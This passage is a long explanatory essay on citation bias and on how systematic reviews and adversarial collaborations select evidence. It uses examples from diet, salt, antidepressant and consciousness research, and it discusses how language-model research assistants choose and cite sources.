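The second row matters most for an assistant that prefers sources weighing rival hypotheses. At a ratio of 2.7, a reference list with equal numbers of studies on each side is what one would expect if only 27% of the available studies were supportive, even though the list looks fair. The ratios are averages over many fields, so they show how large the distortion could be but can't be used to correct a particular article.

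Leaving studies out can also reverse a conclusion. Bishop (2019), in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, gives the example of ten experiments on one effect, of which three found a significant result and seven did not. Each experiment had an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect was real and a 5% chance if it wasn't. A significant result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05, or 16, and a null result has a ratio of 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. If the odds start even, the ten experiments together bring them to about 13 to 1 against the effect. Omitting four of the null results changes the odds to about 38 to 1 in its favour.

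Bishop uses the example to explain what happens when null results go unpublished, but the arithmetic is the same when they are published and an author doesn't cite them. A review that described three successes and three failures would look balanced, but a reader who correctly calculated the odds from those six experiments would be very confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Two camps citing different trials

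Four randomised trials published between 1965 and 1968 tested whether heart attack survivors could avoid another attack by changing the fat in their diet. The researcher who ran the Oslo trial concluded that the diet helped, while those who ran the other three concluded that it did not. No further trial with full results appeared before a US consensus conference in 1984, so for more than a decade every reviewer had the same four trials to choose from. Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, classified 62 reviews from this period by their position on the diet and recorded which trials each one cited.

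| Reviewer's position | Reviews | Citations made, as a share of those possible | Share of those citations that went to the Oslo trial | Reviews citing only trials on their own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported the diet | 28 | 33% | 76% | 23 |
| Did not support it | 17 | 56% | 32% | 5 |
| Neutral | 17 | 68% | 37% | Not applicable |

Some reviews in both camps cited only trials that favoured their own side, but this was much more common among the diet's supporters. Chance might explain much of the selectivity among its opponents, because three of the four trials agreed with them. An opponent who picked two trials at random would have had a 50% chance of picking only favourable ones, while a supporter who picked one at random would have had only a 25% chance of picking Oslo, the one trial that favoured the diet. Even the opponents gave Oslo slightly more than its proportional share of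 a quarter of their citations.

Leng couldn't tell whether reviewers chose trials to match their opinions or formed their opinions from the few trials they knew. Someone who had read only the Oslo trial could honestly have supported the diet. Either way, the two camps disagreed partly because they used different evidence, as also happened in the controversy over dietary salt.

The neutral reviews offer some support for comparative preference, since they used more of the evidence than either camp. But this is partly a result of how Leng defined them, because a reviewer usually has to find conflicting trials before reporting that the trials conflict. The neutral reviews were also far from complete, as 11 of the 17 omitted at least one of only four trials.

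### How a claim becomes an accepted fact

Greenberg (2009) studied what happens when authors take their references from one another. Bishop describes how Greenberg traced the claim that a protein called β amyloid helps to cause a particular muscle disease. He classified each paper as positive, negative or neutral about the claim and mapped the citations between them. Negative papers received far fewer citations than positive ones, and lower quality did not explain the difference. Influential reviews directed readers towards the positive papers, and some papers misreported what their references had found. Researchers who wanted to study the disease in animals then cited almost only positive papers to justify their experiments.

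Greenberg called this process an information cascade. Each new paper in the chain makes the claim look better established, even if it adds no new data on it. Its author need not be dishonest. Many researchers trust a published summary instead of reading the original studies, and even those who read every study it cites won't find the ones it omitted. Leng cites an estimate that authors have read only about 20% of the works in their bibliographies.

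Bishop found a similar chain in research on autism. A 2013 paper stated that part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, is smaller in autistic children, and cited a brain-imaging study. That study had found a difference only relative to the rest of the cerebellum, not in absolute size. Of the 16 imaging studies in a meta-analysis, five reported a larger cerebellum in autism and one reported a smaller one. Other researchers were using mice with damaged cerebellums as a model of autism, and Bishop suspects that few of those researchers knew the human evidence was in dispute.

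Bishop also caught herself citing selectively. For a year or two she gave talks citing three twin studies that found a strong genetic influence on language disorders. She left out a fourth that did not, although she knew it well and had worked with its authors. Asking whether she was trustworthy would not have revealed the omission, which she noticed only when she checked the literature for a review.

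An assistant that finds sources by following reference lists would tend to find papers that others had already cited and miss the neglected ones. For this reason, Urlings and colleagues deliberately didn't search reference lists when they assembled the literature on bisphenol A. A database search is slower, but it doesn't depend on which papers earlier authors cited.

Even an author who cites fairly can draw only on published studies. Antidepressant trials show how these biases accumulate, because researchers register the trials in advance and others can later check what happened to each one. Bishop reproduces an analysis that found nearly all of the positive trials were published, but only about half of the null trials were. Some of the published null trials reported their outcomes selectively or described them in a misleadingly positive way. The remaining published null trials received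 fewer citations.

Suppose that 50 of 100 trials are positive and 50 are null. If journals publish all of the positive trials and half of the null ones, 67% of the published trials are positive. If each positive trial then receives 1.6 times as many citations as each null one, positive trials get 76% of the citations, before allowing for any misleading reports. Gøtzsche's comparison would detect only the increase from 67% to 76%, because it measures a reference list against published studies. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI systems for scientific research have the same problem because they learn from a literature that makes hypotheses look more successful than they are. Reading more of that literature won't supply the missing results.

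### Journal prestige and other explanations

A study can attract citations because it appeared in a famous journal, so some researchers adjust for the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles. Jannot and colleagues (2013) found that statistically significant studies received twice as many citations as non-significant ones, but the association disappeared after they adjusted for impact factor.

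Gøtzsche argues that this adjustment is wrong, as do Misemer, Platts-Mills and Jones (2016) in *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke*. Prestigious journals may be more likely to accept a study because its result is positive. If so, prestige is one of the ways positive results attract citations, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. Jannot and colleagues recognised this problem themselves. But some adjustment would be justified if prestigious journals accept better studies and better studies deserve more citations. Duyx and colleagues found no relation between a study's quality and its citations, which weakens the case for adjusting.

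Whether to adjust the ratio for the influence of journals also depends on the purpose of the calculation. Adjusting makes sense when the aim is to find out whether authors consciously favour positive results. But the unadjusted ratio is the relevant one for judging whether the references an assistant follows are representative, because a reader gets the same skewed sample whether the skew began with editors or authors.

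Misemer and colleagues examined eight trials of alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in stroke patients. The two positive trials received an average of 333 citations a year, the four neutral ones 96 and the two negative ones 35. Six of the eight had appeared in major general medical journals. Some of the extra citations to the positive trials may be justified, since a trial that leads doctors to adopt a treatment becomes a standard reference for it. However, the largest trial, with 3,035 patients, was neutral and received only 104 citations a year.

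Study quality also had little effect on citations in research on job strain and heart disease. In *Don't Let the Truth Get in the Way of a Good Story*, Kivimäki, Batty and colleagues (2014) compared seven cohort studies and found that those reporting higher risks tended to receive more citations. The most-cited study, by Kivimäki himself, had the lowest quality score of the six that were scored. Seven studies are too few for a general estimate, so this is only an illustration.

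Citation bias sometimes favors negative results. Gøtzsche describes a 1995 analysis of eight reviews of pneumococcal vaccines, which were twice as likely to cite unsupportive trials as supportive ones. All seven trials in adults published before 1980 had supported the vaccine, and six of the seven published later had not, so the reviewers may simply have preferred recent work. Researchers could also have an interest in finding no effect. Kivimäki and colleagues suggest that those funded by tobacco companies might prefer to cite studies that found no link between smoking and disease. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that the positive side of every literature is inflated by a factor of 1.6 or 2.7.

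### References chosen by language models

Language models cite papers that are already highly cited much more often than other papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references written by ten models and kept those that existed. The median reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 in the four fields covered. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier experiments that found the same pattern.

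A model with this preference can reproduce citation bias even without selecting studies by their results. For example, of the eight alteplase trials, the two with the most total citations are the only two with positive results, so an assistant that read only those two would find unanimous support for the drug. The largest trial, which was neutral, ranks seventh.

Chatbots that search the web may depend less on a study's fame. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, asked three chatbots medical questions taken from 20 new Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence, and told them to find the original studies. The average answer cited 39% of the studies the Cochrane reviewers had included. GPT-5.5 found 63%, Claude Sonnet 5 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17%. The studies the chatbots found had more citations than those they missed,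 but the difference was not significant after the researchers accounted for sample size, publication year and open access. Sample size was the only clear predictor of whether a chatbot found a study, and each doubling raised the odds by 50%.

A preference for larger trials is easier to defend because they usually give more precise estimates. For alteplase, it would put the large neutral trial first. It would also improve on some human practice. Gøtzsche notes that only seven of 44 later reports of trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in surgery, cited the largest earlier trial. But an assistant that misses most of the smaller trials could still get a skewed sample if their results differ from those of the larger ones.

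Models also tend to cite other work less critically than people do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers on language processing, removed sentences that contained citations, and asked six models to write replacements with real references. Of the original sentences, 19% contrasted the work with another paper or disagreed with it, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' replacements. The models replaced 12.5% to 31.1% of critical sentences with supportive ones, but no more than 7.6% of supportive sentences with critical ones. Giving GPT-5.1 access to web search made almost no difference.

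The models were given only one sentence on either side of the gap, along with details such as the paper's title, which may not have shown that the author was about to criticise something. This limited context could explain why the models expressed disagreement less often than the human authors, but not why five of the six were also more supportive. The experiment measured the attitude expressed in the citing sentence, not the findings of the cited study, so it doesn't show that models favour positive results. But it suggests that an assistant could draw on sources that weigh rival hypotheses and still leave out some of their disagreement when it writes its report.

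Asking several models to choose references would correct only part of these preferences. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave 11 models the titles and abstracts of 30 papers, drawn at random from 120, and let them cite up to ten. They invented the author names and hid the citation counts, but the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still tended to favour the same papers. The most popular tenth of papers received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Even the best mixture of models kept about 55% of the excess concentration. Eight human experts showed no detectable shared preference, although one of them made most of the choices. All the papers concerned one machine-learning technique, so the result may not apply to medicine. Still, it is a reason not to count agreement between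 models as independent confirmation that a study is important.

Xiao and colleagues developed the closest equivalent to Gøtzsche's measure for AI. They scored documents from −1 to 1 by which side of a question they supported, then compared the average score of the documents an agent read with the average for all available documents. In searches of medical studies, the two averages differed by 0.17. When a public research agent searched a collection of arguments about disputed claims, the average for its first two documents differed from the average for the whole collection by 0.57. In 49% of those runs, the two documents gave the wrong overall direction (positive, neutral or negative).

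The researchers had manipulated the order of the documents, so these gaps mainly show how strongly search order can skew what an agent reads. They measured the size of each gap, but not whether agents favoured positive findings. The Cochrane experiment could be extended to test this, because it already lists the available studies and records which ones each chatbot cited. Adding each study's results, which the original analysis left out, would show whether chatbots favour positive studies, and whether they do so more or less than the 1.6 to 1 ratio that Duyx and colleagues found among human authors.

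## How systematic reviews select studies by method instead of conclusion

Authors who are free to choose their references can skew the evidence without misquoting any study. In a systematic review, the reviewers give up most of that freedom by deciding which kinds of study will count before they look at the results, then trying to find every study that qualifies. The best-known rules come from Cochrane, an international network that reviews healthcare research.

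Pooling the results of every trial can answer a question long before most researchers notice. Gøtzsche describes an analysis that combined trials of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, in the order they appeared. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had together shown that the drug reduced deaths. Researchers ran another 25 trials with 34,542 patients by 1988, and the estimate hardly changed. Many of those patients did not receive the drug, even though there was already good evidence for it.

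### The steps of a review

| Step | What the reviewers do | Bias this is meant to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Publish the question and methods before starting | Changing the rules to suit the results |
| Eligibility criteria | Define which participants, treatments and study designs qualify | Choosing studies for their conclusions |
| Search | Search several databases and trial registers, in any language | Missing studies that are hard to find because of their results |
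| Screening | Have two people check each study independently | One person's mistakes and preferences |
| Data collection | Group all reports of the same study and extract results in duplicate | Counting a study twice or copying it wrongly |
| Risk-of-bias assessment | Judge each result with a standard tool | Trusting results that a flawed design could have produced |
| Synthesis | Combine similar studies by methods chosen in advance | Picking the analysis that gives the preferred answer |
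| Certainty rating | Rate the evidence for each outcome | Sounding more confident than the evidence allows |

The protocol usually defines the question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcomes. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) explain in *Starting a review*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, that reviewers should make judgements that don't depend on what the studies found. Otherwise, a reviewer who knew that the French cohort had linked aspartame to cancer could write criteria that included or excluded that study. A protocol can't remove this problem, because reviewers usually know some of the literature already. Cochrane therefore wants each team to include specialists in review methods as well as experts on the subject, and it won't publish a review by one person.

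Reviewers sometimes have to change their criteria when something unexpected comes up. In *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped*, McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024) allow this if reviewers explain the change and don't base it on the findings. Reviewers also can't exclude a trial just because its authors reported an outcome in an unusable form. Authors may report disappointing outcomes less fully, so leaving out these trials could make a treatment look better than it is.

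Cochrane's *Performing the review (C24-C75)* requires reviewers to search at least Cochrane's own register of trials, the medical database MEDLINE and, if they have access, the medical database Embase. Reviewers list the synonyms for each concept, join them with OR, then join the concepts with AND. A search on aspartame might combine "aspartame OR NutraSweet OR E951" with "cancer OR tumour OR neoplasm". Leaving out "risk" and "safe" would avoid the slant that a user's own phrasing can introduce. Reviewers must also search registers of clinical trials, which can reveal unpublished trials.

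Broad searches retrieve many irrelevant records. According to *Search strategy development*, an examination of 94 health reviews found that typically only about 3% of the records retrieved were relevant. People have to screen the records, and they miss some relevant studies. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, 280 people recruited through an online platform made 24,942 decisions about abstracts from two published reviews. A single screener missed 13% of the relevant studies. If two screeners made independent mistakes at that rate, and kept every study that either of them selected, they would miss about 2%. The real gain is probably smaller, because some abstracts confuse everyone.

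Cochrane requires reviewers to check the reference lists of the studies they include, which could let citation bias back in because authors tend to cite positive studies more often. Vassar, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Citation bias in otolaryngology systematic reviews*, found that reviewers had searched reference lists by hand for 390 of 539 reviews on ear, nose and throat medicine. For 228 of those, they had done no other supplementary search, such as checking a trial register. The researchers didn't measure whether this changed any results. They recommend that reviewers repeat the analysis without the studies found through reference lists, but no review in their sample listed those studies.

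The reviewers then assess the risk of bias in each important result. For a randomised trial, they check whether chance decided who received the treatment, whether staff could have guessed the next assignment, whether patients and assessors knew who was treated, how many people dropped out, and whether the researchers reported only some of their outcomes. Two people make these judgements independently and record the evidence for each, such as a quotation from the trial report. They also look for retractions and corrections.

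If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers combine them in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise results. They must also examine how much the results vary and follow the protocol when comparing subgroups. Cochrane tells them to focus on the size of the effect and its confidence interval instead of statistical significance, because authors often mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that a treatment does nothing.

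### Rating certainty with GRADE

Most reviewers now rate the evidence with GRADE, a system that more than 100 organisations have adopted, including the World Health Organization. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, set out its four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies normally starts at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

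- risk of bias in the studies
- inconsistency, when results differ widely and nobody can explain why
- indirectness, when the studies tested somewhat different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question
- imprecision, when the confidence interval is too wide to support a clear answer
- publication bias, when studies are probably missing because of their results

Each problem usually lowers the rating by one level, or by two if it is very serious. Reviewers can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is large, if it increases with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have worked against the result.

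Reviewers rate the certainty of evidence separately for each outcome, so one review can contain several ratings. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a review of compression stockings on long flights. Nine trials with 2,637 passengers found that stockings reduced the risk of blood clots without symptoms by about 90%, and the reviewers rated this evidence high. They rated the evidence on clots in surface veins moderate, because the confidence interval included a possible small increase. They rated the evidence on swelling low, because the researchers had used an unvalidated scale and the people scoring it knew who had worn stockings. An assistant that reported "high-certainty evidence supports compression stockings" would be right about clots without symptoms but would overstate the evidence on the other two outcomes.

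Most human studies of aspartame and cancer are observational, so GRADE would normally start by rating that evidence as low certainty. A cancer rate about 15% higher, as in the French cohort, is far below the doubling of risk that reviewers look for before calling an effect large. "Low certainty" means that the true effect may differ considerably from the estimate, and an assistant can't convert that rating into a probability without further assumptions.

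### How this differs from preferring comparative sources

Reviewers check whether a study's design addresses rival explanations, and they don't exclude a trial because its authors ignored them. Random assignment makes it unlikely that heavier people ended up in one group, so differences in weight become a poor explanation for the result. Blinding makes patients' expectations a poor explanation too. The trial tests both explanations even if its authors never mention them. A cohort study remains open to confounding even if its authors discuss the problem at length.

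An assistant that required primary studies to discuss rival hypotheses would lose good data. If ten equally large trials tested a treatment and only four of the papers included an alternative explanation for the results, leaving out the other six trials would make the confidence interval about 58% wider. It could also bias the estimate, because researchers have an obvious reason to discuss other explanations when their treatment fails but may see no need when it works. Selecting trials by their discussion sections could then amount to selecting them by their results, which the protocol is supposed to prevent.

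It is more reasonable to expect a review to weigh rival hypotheses, since that is its purpose. Cochrane requires reviewers to cover a treatment's possible harms so that its reviews don't become one-sided. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) provides a 27-item checklist of what every systematic review should report. Under this checklist, reviewers should give their full search strategy for every database, name the studies that seemed to qualify but were excluded, and explain why. Reporting these exclusions helps with the main weakness of narrative reviews, because readers can see what is missing.

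Other scientists pay some attention to these assessments, but not much. *Directing scientists away from potentially biased publications* (Salandra, Criscuolo and Salter, 2021) used Cochrane reviews to identify papers with a high risk of bias from selective reporting and matched them with similar low-risk papers. After the reviews appeared, the high-risk papers received 7.9% fewer citations a year than the low-risk ones. An assistant that judged papers by their citation counts would barely notice this difference, so it would do better to read the risk-of-bias table.

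### The salt controversy

Two teams can follow fixed rules and still choose different studies because their rules differ. In *Why do we think we know what we know?*, Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016) examined the long dispute over whether whole populations should eat less salt. Supporters argue that salt raises blood pressure and so causes heart attacks and strokes, while opponents argue that very low intakes may also be harmful. The researchers found ten systematic reviews that together included 48 primary studies. If one review had included a study, the chance that another had also included it was 27%, or 15% for randomised trials. The reviews covered between 12% and 48% of the studies that Trinquart and colleagues considered eligible.

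The reviews also tended to include studies that agreed with their conclusions.

| Conclusion of the review | Reviews | Share of agreeing studies they included | Share of those same studies that other reviews included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating less salt helps | 4 | 44% | 23% |
| It does not help | 3 | 42% | 14% |
| Inconclusive | 3 | 90% | 5% |

This pattern could arise even if the reviewers didn't choose studies for their results, because a review that happens to include more supportive studies is more likely to reach a supportive conclusion. The reviews also differed in scope. About a third of the 48 studies followed the general population, while 17% followed people with heart failure, for whom salt might have a different effect. But Trinquart and colleagues argue that the disagreement is too great for differences in selection criteria to explain. They think it reflects a dispute about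 what should count as evidence.

Choosing which evidence to use was difficult because neither the trials nor the observational studies were satisfactory. Only 27% of the 48 studies were randomised trials. Most of the others were observational, and Trinquart and colleagues cite an assessment of 26 such studies that found flaws in nearly all of them that could reverse the direction of the result. Reviewers who accept only trials have few studies to work with, while those who accept cohort studies have to decide which flaws to tolerate. Recording these decisions in advance makes them visible, but it can't make them neutral if the reviewers already know which studies each rule will admit.

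An assistant that read only one of these reviews would get an answer that depended on which review it found. It should look for all of them, compare their lists of included studies, and identify which criteria explain the differences. It could then report, for example, that the answer depends on whether cohort studies count. It should also search for studies that the reviews did not include. Trinquart and colleagues found six eligible studies that every review had missed, and seven more published after the latest review's search.

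### Industry ties and redundant reviews

Some authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, studied 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. According to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reviews by authors affiliated with the tobacco industry were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful. This figure compares odds rather than probabilities, so if 10% of independent reviews had reached that conclusion, about 91% of the industry-affiliated reviews would have.

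With a gap that large, the industry reviews' verdict is almost no evidence either way. Readers often couldn't have known to discount it, because three quarters of the articles didn't disclose their funding. Very few of the 106 reviews were systematic, so the result mainly shows what can happen when authors choose their studies freely.

Systematic methods don't remove the problem. In *Salt and the assault of opinion on evidence* (2016), a commentary on the salt study, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis describes 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants published over seven years. Industry was involved in 79% of them. Of the 55 with industry authors, 54 included no caveats about the drugs, while half of those without industry involvement included some. An assistant that picked five of the 185 at random would have a 31% chance of reading only reviews with industry involvement. The reviews are also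 far from independent, since reviews of the same drugs share many trials.

A missing caveat doesn't show that a review's numbers are wrong. Ioannidis notes that reviewers with the same combined results can reach different conclusions, depending on whether they emphasise benefits or harms. An assistant can partly avoid this by reading the effect sizes and certainty ratings instead of the written conclusion. But reviewers can also influence the numbers through their choice of outcomes, follow-up periods and statistical models. Ioannidis concludes that reviews can't settle the argument about salt after the fact, and that settling it requires large, long-term randomised trials.

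Researchers also disagree about who should write reviews. Cochrane doesn't allow companies to fund reviews if they have an interest in the outcome, but strong opinions can bias a reviewer too. Neal (2016), who argued that the overall evidence favours eating less salt, chaired the Australian division of a group that campaigns for it. Ioannidis reports that other commentators wanted nobody who had expressed an opinion on salt to write guidelines, and wondered whether anyone would be left. Others have suggested leaving out subject experts. Lasserson and colleagues reject this, because experts know how doctors use a treatment and which other factors affect the outcome.

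### Grading a review with AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS

An assistant can't assume that a review is sound just because its authors followed PRISMA, since authors can clearly describe a poor search. Page and colleagues warn that their checklist covers reporting and shouldn't be used to judge a review's quality, for which there are two other tools.

AMSTAR 2, which Shea and colleagues published in 2017, is a set of 16 questions for assessing reviews of healthcare interventions. Its developers considered seven areas critical: a protocol written in advance, an adequate search, reasons for excluding studies, an assessment of risk of bias, suitable statistical methods, attention to risk of bias when interpreting the results, and an investigation of publication bias. If a review has no critical flaws, confidence in it is rated high when it has at most one minor weakness and moderate when it has more. One critical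 flaw makes the rating low, and more than one makes it critically low.

Assessors use ROBIS, published by Whiting and colleagues in 2016, to judge a review's risk of bias instead of rating confidence in it. They look for problems in the eligibility criteria, the search and selection of studies, the collection and appraisal of data, and the synthesis. They then decide whether the overall risk is low, high or unclear. A review with a problem can still be rated low risk if its authors recognised the problem and allowed for it in their conclusions.

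Neither tool would have resolved the salt controversy, because two reviews could use different but defensible criteria, apply them carefully and both receive good ratings. Conflicts of interest are also outside AMSTAR 2's critical areas, so a review whose authors did not disclose their funding could still receive a high confidence rating if it had no other weakness. An assistant should therefore check the authors' interests separately.

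### AI in systematic reviews

AI systems are much better at some steps of a review than others. Searching is a weak point, since the best chatbot in the Cochrane experiment found only 63% of the studies. The chatbots answered questions instead of running the structured database searches that Cochrane requires, so we can't infer much from this figure about what a model could do with better tools. But the result does show that an ordinary chatbot search isn't a substitute for a systematic one.

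Screening results are much stronger. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR, a system that uses language models for most of the review process. It correctly kept 96.7% of relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers, and correctly rejected 97.9% of irrelevant ones, compared with 98.1%. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for humans. The researchers then used it to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. In a typical review, it found two eligible studies that the original reviewers had probably missed.

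Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, of which 150 are relevant, the typical 3%. A system with otto-SR's rates would keep about 145 of the relevant records and 102 irrelevant ones, leaving 247 for a closer look. A single human screener who missed 13% of the relevant records would keep about 130 of them.

Good screening can't make up for a poor search. If a search finds 63% of the relevant studies and the screener keeps 96.7% of those, the review includes 61% of the relevant studies. An assistant with limited computing time would therefore gain more from searching another database than from screening the same results again. A second screening also helps less if the same model does it, because the model is likely to repeat its mistakes.

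Cochrane allows reviewers to use AI under conditions set out in a 2025 joint position statement with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which also set standards for reviews. The human authors remain responsible for the whole review, must be able to show that AI doesn't weaken its methods, and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. PRISMA 2020 already called for details of automation tools used to select studies, collect data or assess risk of bias.

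These conditions matter most during appraisal, because it depends on judgement. An assistant can make its appraisals easier to check by supporting each one with a quotation, as Cochrane requires of human reviewers. For example, a reader can quickly verify "high risk of bias, because the report states that the nurses knew which patients received the drug", but would find it hard to dispute "high risk of bias" without the reason.

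### When no systematic review exists

Many contested questions have no systematic review, or only an outdated one. An assistant can still use the parts of the method that take little effort. Suppose a user asks whether a newly approved sweetener affects blood sugar. Before reading any results, the assistant could write down which people, comparisons, outcomes and study designs it would include. It could then use neutral search terms in at least two databases and a trial register, and apply its criteria to everything it found.

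The assistant could extract each study's methods and results before reading the discussion section, so that a persuasive interpretation wouldn't affect its judgement of the design. It should count each study once, however many pages describe it. A register entry with no matching publication would also be informative, because somebody may have completed the trial and never reported it.

The assistant could then use GRADE's five reasons to explain how confident it is. If the only evidence came from two small trials that lasted a week, it would mention imprecision, and also indirectness if the user wanted to know about years of use. It should also say what it searched, which studies it left out, and that this was a quick search, not a systematic review.

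These methods work best when people broadly agree on what a good study looks like, as they usually do for drugs. The methods help less with questions such as why a war began or whether a new kind of law will work, for which there may be no trials and only one relevant case. If no study meets its criteria, the assistant should report that before considering weaker evidence, because otherwise it would be changing its rules after seeing the results.

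## How adversarial collaborations and paired advocates test rival hypotheses

Choosing studies by their methods works only if researchers agree on which methods are sound, and in the salt controversy they did not. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree, before anyone sees the data, on what each possible result would mean. The resulting paper should treat the rival hypotheses fairly, since supporters of each helped write it.

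### How opponents run a study together

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, describe a procedure that Kahneman had drafted and the three of them revised after trying it:

1. Instead of writing a critique, a researcher invites the opponent to do a joint study. They can ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter.
2. Each side names results that would change its mind, at least to some extent, and explains how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records these statements so that nobody can misremember them later.
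3. The two sides agree on a first study. They accept in advance that it will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more experiment.
4. The arbiter controls the data and settles disagreements about later experiments.
5. Everyone publishes one paper. If the two sides still disagree, each writes its own discussion, to a length fixed in advance. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other.

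In the second step, the researchers commit to what would change their verdict while the results could still go against them. Readers rarely get this from an ordinary paper, where an author who explains in the discussion section what would have changed the verdict already knows that it didn't happen.

The dispute in 2001 was about Linda, a fictional woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people judge Linda more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people make this mistake, called the conjunction effect, because Linda resembles their idea of a feminist. Hertwig thought some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as including anyone who was either. He predicted the effect would vanish with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists",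 and Kahneman predicted it would not.

Mellers, the arbiter, asked different groups how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. Some participants also judged other descriptions, such as "high school teachers".

| Experiment | Other descriptions to judge | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (joint design) | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
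| 2 (Hertwig's proposal) | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 (Kahneman's proposal) | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's held in the second. Working alone, either man could have run his preferred experiment and published a result that clearly supported him. Together, they found that the result depended on whether people had other items to judge, which neither had expected. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the effect. Kahneman conceded that people can overcome the stereotype under some conditions, and called the second result a complete surprise. Both had also predicted that the wording "bank tellers who are feminists" would remove the effect, but it did not in the first experiment.

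Later work has favoured Kahneman on the original question. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 participants. They found the effect for Linda again and no support for the explanation based on ambiguous wording. They found no conjunction effect for a second story, about a man called James, and FORRT's replication database entry, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, lists the outcome as mixed.

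Mellers and her co-authors thought their method was new. An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledges that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already used a similar one to settle a dispute about goal setting.

### Income and happiness

Kahneman took part in another collaboration two decades later. In 2010, he and Angus Deaton had reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. Kahneman and Deaton had used more than 450,000 responses to a survey with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt worried. Killingsworth had 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, who used their phones to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale.

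*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) describes how Kahneman and Killingsworth, with Mellers as facilitator, looked for an explanation that fitted both findings. Kahneman began by accepting that the phone reports were the better measure, and Killingsworth by accepting that the levelling off was real and should appear somewhere in his own data. They guessed that it affected only an unhappy minority. After adjusting the 2010 threshold for inflation, they expected the levelling off to start at about $100,000 and compared the trends below and above that income.

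The guess was right. Among people at the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income was 1.90 for incomes below $100,000 and 0.34 above, and the second slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope barely changed (1.33 below and 1.21 above). At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which nobody had predicted.

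The paper identifies a mistake on each side. At high incomes, people in the 2010 survey averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings, so the questions couldn't separate happy people from very happy ones, and Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hid the different patterns among happy and unhappy people.

This collaboration departed from the 2001 procedure in ways that weaken it. The team reanalysed data that one side had already published, and Killingsworth, not the arbiter, did the analysis. Deaton took no part, and a note in the paper tells readers not to assume that he endorses its conclusions. The effects are also small, with median happiness differing by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Although the paper is subtitled "A conflict resolved", Bennedsen (2024)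 argued less than a year later, in *Income and emotional well-being*, that well-being levels off at around $200,000.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium ran a much larger collaboration to test two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and the theory's supporters place consciousness mainly at the back of the brain.

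Leading supporters of each theory, including Stanislas Dehaene for the workspace theory and Giulio Tononi for integrated information theory, co-authored Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The results appeared in Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded brain activity with MRI scanners in 120 people, magnetic sensors in 102, and electrodes inside the brains of 34 epilepsy patients.

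| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
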